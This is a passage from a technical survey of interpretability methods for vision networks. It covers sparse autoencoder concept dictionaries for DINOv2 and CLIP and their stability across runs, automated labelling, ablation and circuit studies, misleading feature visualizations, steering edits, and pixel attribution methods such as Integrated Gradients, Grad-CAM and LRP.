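Most recent work of this kind on vision studies CLIP, a family of transformers trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, a family trained on images alone. Among these studies, Fel, Wang and colleagues built the largest dictionary for DINOv2's final representation, finding 32,000 directions in a layer with 768 units. DINOv2 represents each patch of the image as a vector called a token. They reconstructed the tokens with an R² above 88%, using eight directions per token on average.

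R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. A value of 88% is good for so few active directions, but the remaining 12% is not necessarily noise. A concept that is rare, or that changes the activations only slightly, could be missing from the dictionary without lowering R² much.

Some of the directions encode concepts that nobody would have listed in advance. Fel, Lubana and colleagues found one direction in DINOv2 for the shadows of dogs, one for barbers but not their clients, and one for the edges of petals. Fel, Wang and colleagues describe a group of directions they call "Elsewhere" concepts. In an image that contains a rabbit, for example, such a direction is active everywhere except on the rabbit. The classifier they trained on DINOv2 relied heavily on these directions.

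Vision researchers have no agreed way to measure whether directions are meaningful. *DB-KSVD* (2025), which tests another algorithm for finding directions in DINOv2, notes that they lack a standard benchmark like the one language researchers have. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* proposes a monosemanticity score. For one unit or direction, the score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate network, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. When people chose which of two sets of images was more clearly about one thing, their choice matched the score 79% of the time.

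In each CLIP layer the study examined, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best direction from an autoencoder with no more directions than the layer has units scored at least 0.57, and the best from one with 64 times as many scored 1.00. The smaller autoencoder's result is more convincing because the improvement doesn't come from having more directions. The perfect score means less because it belongs to the single best direction out of tens of thousands, and a direction that is active on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1.

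The score also depends on which network is used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the score rises when that network's representations point in similar directions, because every pair of images then looks alike. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same network to measure similarity.

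*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) used a stricter test and got more modest results. It looked for directions in DINOv2 that cover a whole broad category rather than one narrow class within it. Only 479 of the 491,520 autoencoder directions from all layers, about one in a thousand, covered a category almost completely. None of the 61,440 original units did, and at most six of an equal number of random directions did. The autoencoders clearly found something that the original units didn't show.

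### Stability across training runs

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same activations can produce two different dictionaries of directions. A direction that reflects something in the vision network should appear in both. To measure how well the dictionaries agree, a researcher pairs each direction in the first with one in the second, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match, and averages the cosine of the angle between paired directions. The average is 1 if the dictionaries are identical.

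Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 directions on DINOv2 four times each. Semi-NMF, in the table below, is a variant of CRAFT's factorisation that allows negative numbers in the directions.

| Method | R² | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with the simple penalty | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 90% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89% | 0.93 |

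They interpret the 0.54 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are different. The average alone can't establish this, since it would be the same if every direction had changed moderately. Either way, a researcher who named 2,000 TopK directions would have to revise much of her list after another training run.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues propose the archetypal autoencoder as a remedy. It groups the activations into clusters and requires every direction to be close to a weighted average of the cluster centres. This keeps the directions out of parts of the space where the network never produces activations. Agreement rises to 0.93 with hardly any loss in R².

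Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, give a simpler reason for the rise. The archetypal autoencoders in the comparison all began with the cluster centres themselves as their directions. Two runs were identical before training started, and the agreement at the end may only show that neither moved far. The ordinary autoencoders began from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung separated the two factors in the example code that Fel, Lubana and colleagues had published. Converted to the same scale of agreement, their results for DINOv2 are:

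| Autoencoder | Starting directions | R² | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 57% | 0.57 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 54% | 0.76 |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 57% | 0.93 |

An ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same starting point as the archetypal one was more stable, so the restriction on the directions didn't produce the agreement. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal autoencoders random starting points, though only on a language model, and the dictionaries moved towards each other more slowly than ordinary ones did.

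The objection to the stability claim is persuasive, but the evidence from vision is limited. The code uses images from a single class, rabbits, and Brzozowski and Chung tried only one group of settings. Their criticism also does not rule out the method's other benefits. In tests with collages of known objects, archetypal autoencoders recovered the objects on DINOv2 with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. The 32,000 directions in *Into the Rabbit Hull* come from an archetypal autoencoder, and the paper cites its stability as the reason for using it. Those directions may well be meaningful, but it is now unclear whether they are reproducible.

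Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, try to make runs with different starting points converge on the same directions. They suspect that the instability comes from the encoder, which estimates all the coefficients in a single pass. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder and instead searches step by step for the best coefficients for each activation, and only then adjusts the directions. On artificial data with known directions, it recovered nearly all of them in all 16 settings, while ordinary autoencoders failed when there were many directions or when some were much rarer than others. Runs that agreed more with each other also recovered more of the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using agreement between runs as a check on real networks, where the true directions are unknown.

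Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of 12,288 directions on CLIP with three random seeds. About 9,000 of ConSDL's directions had close counterparts in the other runs (a cosine above 0.7), compared with about 4,000 for an autoencoder with the simple penalty. The advantage is smaller against stronger methods. Averaged over two vision and two language models, agreement between runs was only 1.9% better for ConSDL's directions than for those of the best alternative, although it was 13.3% better for the coefficients. ConSDL also takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

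One control experiment with ConSDL shows that high agreement can be misleading even without a shared starting point. ConSDL penalizes directions that are active together and nearly identical. Without this penalty, agreement on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were duplicates.

The number of directions a researcher asks for also affects which concepts she finds. With 3,072 directions, ConSDL found one for golden retrievers in CLIP. With 12,288, it found six directions related to that one, which responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Neither set of directions is wrong, and the network doesn't determine whether "golden retriever" is one concept or six.

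A harder test is whether directions reappear in a different network. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compared directions from DINOv2 with directions from its successor, DINOv3, and found that many had no counterpart. It concludes that these are artefacts and proposes analysing another quantity instead of activations. The conclusion depends on the assumption that DINOv3 refined DINOv2's features. If DINOv3 learned some different features, a direction could be real in DINOv2 and absent from DINOv3.

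Some concepts may also be regions of the activation space rather than directions in it. Fel, Wang and colleagues started from the usual assumption that each activation is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, and found that DINOv2 fits it only partly. Many of the directions they found cluster together, and the tokens of one image lie close to a smooth surface with few dimensions. They propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of typical examples. A patch of a rabbit's ear might lie near "rabbit" among the animals, near "brown" among the colours and near "fluffy" among the textures. A concept would then be the region around a typical example, and going further in the same direction would eventually leave the region instead of giving more of the concept. They connect this with attention, since each head of an attention layer outputs a weighted average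 and the layer adds these averages up. They present the idea as a hypothesis with some supporting signs. If it is correct, a sparse autoencoder will cover one such region with several directions, and so will list more concepts than the network has.

### Labels from language models

Nobody can look through the top images for 32,000 directions, so researchers have begun to name them automatically. *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (Bykov, 2026) includes a method that describes units in vision networks with short texts. Typically, the researcher collects the images that activate a unit most, highlights the active regions, and has an image-to-text model describe what they have in common. The vocabulary is much larger than Broden's, so researchers no longer have to label a unit that responds to horizontal lines "crosswalk".

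The obvious danger is a label that is true but too general. Most photographs that activate a dog unit also show "an animal outdoors". MILAN, a method from 2022, counters this by choosing the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

where E is the set of highlighted regions. The first term is high if the description fits the regions, and the second subtracts an amount that is larger for descriptions that would fit almost anything. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.4 given the regions and 0.2 in general, while "dog" has 0.3 and 0.02. The ratio is 2 for "animal" and 15 for "dog", so "dog" wins although it is less probable.

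A language model will write a fluent description even for images that have nothing in common, so a label needs to be tested on images that weren't used to write it. One option is to generate images from the label and check whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to unrelated images. This catches plainly wrong labels but not incomplete ones, because a unit that responds to both cellphones and rulers would still pass the test for "cellphone".

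The images that most activate a direction are sometimes a poor basis for labeling it. For an "Elsewhere" direction for rabbits, these images presumably all contain rabbits, so a model shown the whole images may label the direction "rabbit". If shown only the active regions, it may label the direction "grass" or "background". An accurate description would be something like "the parts of a rabbit picture that are not rabbit", but there is no ordinary word for this.

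## Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

A match between a unit and a concept such as grass is only a correlation, and the network's output may not depend on the unit. Suppose a network's last layer has one unit for horns and one for grass, and the network calculates

cow score = 3 × horns + 0 × grass

Recording the activations would reveal an excellent grass detector, but its output doesn't affect the cow score because its weight is zero. The zero weight is easy to spot in this example, but in a real network, a unit affects the output along thousands of paths through later layers, and their contributions can cancel out.

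Changing an activation shows what the network would have done if that activation had been different, which inspecting it cannot show. Suppose one unit responds to horns and another to grass. If horns and grass always appear together in the photographs, both units predict the "cow" label equally well, but changing one unit at a time shows which one the network's "cow" score depends on.

### Switching off units

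In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues added such tests to Network Dissection. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. To remove a unit, they set its output to zero without retraining the network.

They then measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered this accuracy on the training images, and made the final measurements on separate images. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

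| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The other classes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

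The damage was mostly, but not entirely, confined to the chosen class. If all classes have equally many test images, failing on every ski resort image could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, but it fell by 0.7, so accuracy must have dropped slightly on some other classes too, perhaps those with snow or mountains. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit tends to lower overall accuracy only slightly but accuracy on some classes significantly.

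These experiments show that the network needs the output of its "snow" unit to recognise ski resorts. They do not test whether the unit responds to snow in particular or to any large white area. The evidence for snow is still the overlap between the unit's active regions and snow, for which Bau and colleagues kept the loose cut-off of 0.04.

Researchers could check a unit's label more directly in a network that generates pictures, because the unit's effect is visible. Removing 20 "tree" units from a generator of outdoor church scenes erased more than half of the tree pixels, and the network drew the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 "door" units added doors in reasonable places, such as where a window had been, but not on trees or in the sky.

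### Tracing and rebuilding a circuit

Other researchers have tried to work out from the weights how units combine. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. Most of their examples come from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The best-studied example is a family of ten units in an early layer, each of which responds to curved lines at a different orientation.

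*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) first tests whether these units really detect curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units responded to them. The images that activated the unit most strongly were reliably curves, but weak activations were far more common and came from a much more mixed set of images. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to subtle curves that Cammarata missed. Missed curves are a plausible explanation for some images, because a visualization of what had activated the unit often revealed a faint curve.

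They also drew artificial curves, which let them vary one property at a time. The best of these raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. As a curve rotated away from the orientation that most activated one unit, that unit's activation fell and the next unit's rose. However, barely visible changes to a curve could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

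The weights suggest how such a unit works. It has a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each unit in the previous layer. In the grid for an earlier, cruder curve detector with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, while in the grid for a detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The unit therefore adds up short pieces of curve that lie along an arc and subtracts pieces that bend the wrong way. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and that their grids leave out one ReLU between two sets of weights.

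To test this account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021, *Curve Circuits*) built curve detectors from scratch, using a short program to set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. They judged the attempt a success because the artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones did, over a range of radii and orientations.

This is a demanding test, because a wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to reproduce the responses. It shows that the algorithm they describe is enough to detect curves. The original units may still do something more, especially on photographs, which contain much more than drawn curves. The test also covers only the activations of curve units, not the labels the network gives to images. The evidence that later layers use these units is the strong weights connecting them to units for circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

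A test of a circuit for dogs does involve the labels. According to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. Each inhibits the other, and both feed into units that respond to heads facing either way. If this is correct, damaging one pathway should affect how the network classifies animals facing one way. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. He gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how large or specific the effect was.

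Circuits are slow to study. Studying the curve detectors took months instead of the expected week. In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well. Polysemantic units make the work harder because a single weight between two units with five meanings each could represent any of 25 connections.

### Visualizations that mislead

Feature visualization, which the circuits researchers rely on heavily, doesn't show that a unit affects the network's output. Olah and colleagues argue that it establishes a causal link, because everything in the synthesised image is there to raise the unit's activation, but that link is only from the image to the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a visualization can also show something completely different from what the unit responds to in photographs.

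They did this by adding a few units to a trained network. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to donuts. E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and k is a very large number. The new units then calculate

B = ReLU( D − kE )

C = ReLU( F − k(1 − E) )

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. The classifier can easily distinguish visualizations from photographs because a visualization looks artificial throughout its optimization.

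Geirhos and colleagues applied this trick to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could make the units' visualizations show the wrong classes or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. Synthesised images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so this method adds units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. It gave all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide from an auditor what its network does.

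Their theoretical argument is that knowing the highest point of a function reveals little about the rest of it. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a researcher knows only which images produce the two extremes. If she guesses 0.5 for every other image, she will never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because units with the same extremes can respond very differently to other images. For example, one unit might respond only to feathers, while another has the same maximum for the same picture of feathers but reaches 0.99 for donuts. Nor can the researcher be sure from the visualizations whether a new image will produce an activation nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

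Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nobody has tampered with the networks they study, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that tampering may rarely be a realistic threat. The theorem also covers the worst case and does not show how often ordinary training produces a unit with a misleading visualization. Careful researchers also use other evidence. Cammarata and colleagues, for example, insist on checking how a unit responds to real images. Their results from photographs, drawn curves and weights all support the same interpretation, so a misleading visualization alone would not overturn it.

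But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each unit in the last layer, where each unit is known to stand for one class. They fed these images into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was.

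The reply about unaltered networks therefore only partly succeeds. The experiment shows that a recognisable image can activate a network very differently from the photographs it is supposed to represent. But it used one visualization method on last-layer units, so it doesn't show that the images for curve detectors are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, which seems right.

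### Editing learned directions

Switching off a polysemantic unit removes several concepts at once. Sparse autoencoders can separate these concepts. Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that some units that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to interpretable directions. The autoencoders also found curve detectors missing from the original family. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such directions as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

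To edit direction j, a researcher replaces its coefficient fⱼ with a chosen value s. This moves the reconstructed activations by

(s − fⱼ) dⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction itself. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Setting s to zero suppresses the direction, and a large s amplifies it.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how such edits change the probabilities that CLIP assigns to about 5,000 words for an image. They scored each edit by summing the squared changes in probability. The score is about 1 if an edit moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 (10 × 0.1²) if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words. They used 0.1 as the cut-off for calling a direction steerable.

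Of 12,000 directions tested in a late layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these could move all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". A similar share of CLIP's original units was steerable, but an autoencoder has many more directions than the layer has units. In a sample of a quarter of each, the directions could strongly raise the probability of about 550 words, and the units about 50. The score does not measure whether a direction has a single meaning, because a direction that raised "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5.

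Most directions fell below the cut-off, and some had almost no effect. They may encode something that CLIP ignores in this task. Joseph and colleagues suggest that, alternatively, the vocabulary may lack the right word, or a direction may have an effect only in combination with others.

CLIP does not necessarily use the steerable directions either. The researchers raised the steering coefficients as high as 150, where the effect stopped growing. Steering this strongly shows what a direction can do when it overwhelms everything else, but it doesn't show what the direction contributes when CLIP processes an ordinary photograph.

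Suppression is better evidence of use, because it removes only what was already there. Joseph and colleagues report that suppressing directions for blond hair improved CLIP's classification of faces by gender, and that suppressing directions for land and water backgrounds improved its classification of birds. If suppressing these background directions helps, the background must have been influencing the answers. They also suppressed directions for written text, which made CLIP harder to fool by writing "tiger" on a picture of something else. These edits worked best in the middle layers.

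Researchers have also tried such edits on image generators. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports that the edits reliably changed the pictures produced by a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise.

### Compensation and unnatural activations

An ablation with no effect does not prove that the network ignores a unit. Suppose a network has two grass units, a₁ and a₂, and the cow score depends on whichever is larger:

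cow score = max(a₁, a₂)

Suppose two units both detect grass, and the network's score for a class is the larger of their two outputs. If both output 1 for an image of a pasture, removing either leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the score does not depend on grass. Such duplicates are likely, since Bau and colleagues found several concepts, including airplanes and heads, that matched more than one unit. Testing pairs would help, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and more than two units may detect the same concept.

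Duplicates seem to have been a minor problem in the ski resort experiment. Bau and colleagues ranked the units one at a time, so they could have missed units that had backups. But after they removed the top 20, the network could barely recognise ski resorts with the remaining 492, so any backups in that layer were not enough to make up for the loss. Retraining might have let the remaining units compensate. Bau and colleagues cite work on network compression in which networks lost many units and regained their overall accuracy after further training. An ablation without retraining therefore measures how much the existing network depends on the removed units, but not whether a network could learn the task without them.

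The opposite error is to mistake general damage for evidence that the network uses a feature. Later layers have learned to process the activations that real images produce, and an edit can create combinations that no real image would. The severity of this problem depends on the edit. Zero is a normal value for many ReLU units. The curve detector that Cammarata studied most closely is at zero about 89% of the time, so forcing it to zero for one image is a mild change. Forcing 492 of 512 units to zero is extreme, and raising a coefficient to 150 may be too. Joseph and colleagues suspect that some of their edits pushed activations outside the normal range, and that this could explain why some directions had diffuse effects or none.

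Some edits keep activations closer to normal. A researcher can replace a unit's activation with its value for another photograph instead of setting it to zero. That value is realistic, although its combination with the other activations may not be. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that amplifies only the directions already active in an image, so it would not add a dragon to a picture without one. Strong amplification could still push activations outside their normal range.

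It also helps to check that the damage is specific. Removing the 20 units for ski resorts left accuracy over all classes almost unchanged, which general damage can't easily explain, because it should make the network do worse on most images.

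## Attributing a single prediction to parts of the image

Switching off units in a network shows which parts of it the outputs depend on. To find out why the network labelled one photograph "cow", an engineer usually starts with the pixels instead and estimates how much each contributed to the "cow" score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, state the problem formally. Let f(x) be the network's score for one class, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the pixel values of the image, and x′ a second image, the baseline, which stands for the absence of any evidence. An attribution is then a list of numbers

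A(f, x, x′) = (a₁, …, aₙ)

where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the score. An attribution map displays these numbers as a picture, usually with one number per pixel instead of one per colour channel. Akhtar lists saliency maps, relevance scores and importance maps among the other names for the same thing.

The definition doesn't settle what a "contribution" is. Each method gives the word its own meaning, and some of them do without a baseline.

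### The gradient of the score

If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x + b, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. A network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image x₀ it behaves approximately like one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use this approximation:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x − x₀)

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(x₀) is the rate at which the score changes with one pixel value. To make a map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry and keep the largest of the three colour channels' entries at each pixel. The map shows where a small change would affect the score most, but not whether the change would raise or lower it. Other researchers multiply the gradient by the pixel values. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, this product is each pixel's exact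 contribution, wᵢxᵢ.

The gradient only describes tiny changes. Sundararajan and colleagues show why this is a problem with a function of a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 from then on. The score is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline x′ = 0, so the input changed the score. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0. Similarly, if a network assigns a probability near 1 to "cow" for a photograph, the gradient may be close to zero at the pixels that produced that prediction.

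### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the image:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

If the baseline is a black image, the line contains copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to normal. In the example with one input, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. For a real network, averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line approximates the integral.

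Sundararajan and colleagues chose this method by listing properties, or axioms, that a good method should have. They didn't rely on experiments because no experiment they could think of could separate the method's mistakes from the network's odd behaviour on altered images.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the image and the baseline differ in one value and their scores differ, that value gets a nonzero attribution |
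| Sensitivity (b) | A value that the function doesn't depend on gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their attributions |
| Symmetry | Two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values, in both image and baseline, get equal attributions |

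The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a), as the flat function shows. DeepLIFT, a method that avoids flat regions by comparing the activations for the image with those for the baseline, violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. The output is 1 for x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1; x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −1. The output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves these contributions to get attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the sum rises by 1; x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1. The output also rises by 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the attributions at 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

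This is a serious flaw if an attribution is meant to explain the function from images to scores, but less serious if it is meant to explain the calculation inside the network, because f and g calculate their outputs differently.

Someone could accept all six axioms and still reasonably choose a method other than integrated gradients. According to a theorem that *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) restates, implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness together leave only the methods that integrate the gradient along some path from baseline to image, and averages of such methods. The straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry, but an average over several paths can satisfy it too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from other sets of axioms.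 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that every such result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Grad-CAM

Maps of single pixels are detailed, but they don't always depend on the class in question. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, gives nearly the same map for both animals. Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on the last convolutional layer, where units respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. It has three steps:

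1. For each channel k, calculate the gradient of the class score y with respect to every position in the channel's activation map Aᵏ, and average over all Z positions. This gives the channel's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
2. Add up the activation maps with these weights and replace negative results with zero: L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )
3. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has a channel for horns with weight 2 and one for grass with weight −1. At a position where their activations are 3 and 1, the map has the value 6 − 1 = 5. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to show only evidence in favour of the class. A viewer therefore can't distinguish evidence against "cow" from no evidence.

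The map is coarse. For VGG it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224 by 224 image. A cell's activation can also depend on pixels well outside that area. Averaging the gradients loses more information, because a channel that raises the score at one position and lowers it equally at another gets a weight of zero and drops out of the map.

### Passing relevance backwards

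Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts with the score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit j has some relevance Rⱼ and divides it among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If zᵢⱼ is the activation of input i times its weight, then

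Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

*What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the total relevance in each layer is supposed to equal the score. In practice, the constants in the network may absorb some of the relevance.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the relevances become huge. One remedy, the ε-rule, moves the denominator away from zero by a constant ε. Another, the αβ-rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately:

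Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻ ) Rⱼ

Here z⁺ is the size of a positive contribution, z⁻ is the size of a negative one, and α − β = 1. The table shows how a unit divides a relevance of 1 between two inputs that contributed 3 and −1.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| ε-rule with ε = 1 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
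| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Nothing in the network determines which rule is correct, and researchers often combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, uses the ε-rule in the final layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) puts the gradient and the αβ-rules in one framework by redefining propagation as a game in which two players trace routes from the output back to the pixels. In one version, the current player moves to a randomly chosen input of the current unit. Inputs with larger contributions are more likely to be chosen, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. A pixel's relevance is the score times the difference between the weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn and the weight of those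 that reach it on the second's. With the temperature set to 1, this reproduces the αβ-rules exactly, while a lower temperature concentrates the relevance on the strongest routes. A second version of the game reproduces the gradient. The framework makes it easier to see how the rules differ, but it also adds new rules, and the proofs give no reason to prefer one rule over another.

### Propagation in vision transformers

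Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, and the basic LRP rules don't carry over directly to transformers. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each patch draws on every other patch, but they don't show what information a patch passes on, or whether it counts for or against "cow". Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the output, but it gives the same map for every class. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, add that methods of this kind may underestimate the contribution of routes that bypass attention.

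Layer normalization causes a different problem for LRP. The operation subtracts the average from a token's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation, so doubling all the numbers leaves the output unchanged. The gradient multiplied by the numbers therefore adds up to zero, and a rule based on this product loses all the relevance that should pass through the layer. The attention weights also cause problems because they are a non-linear function of the image.

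The usual remedy is to hold the attention weights, averages and standard deviations fixed at their values for that image. The steps that use them are then linear, so relevance can pass through them normally. Suppose the token for a cow's horns takes 90% of its update from the grass because of something in the horns. With the attention fixed, the grass receives relevance for the information it passed on, but the horns receive none for directing attention to the grass. AttnLRP, a method from 2024, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, so it can assign some of this relevance to the horns.

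In *Playing the Network Backward*, holding the attention fixed gave a better localisation score than using the full gradient through the attention block (0.711 against 0.624). The relevance therefore fell more accurately on the object, but this does not show that the attribution was more faithful to the model.

### Covering parts of the image

Instead of following signals through the network, researchers can alter the image and watch the score. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one portion of the image at a time. The attribution of a region r under this method, occlusion, is

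aᵣ = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works on both transformers and convolutional networks. The result depends on the size of the patch that covers part of the image. A small patch may hide only one of a cow's horns and leave the score unchanged because the other horn is still visible.

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, covers many random parts of the image at once. It multiplies the image by a random mask M of ones and zeros, records the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The attribution of pixel i is

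aᵢ = average of f(x ⊙ M) over the masks that leave pixel i visible

The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel is multiplied by its entry in the mask. A pixel that doesn't affect the network's output gets the average score over all the masks rather than zero, so only the differences between pixels' scores are meaningful.

A third approach is to search for the best mask. In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi introduced meaningful perturbations, which give each pixel a value mᵢ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and adjust these values to minimise

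f( m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x′ ) + λ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)

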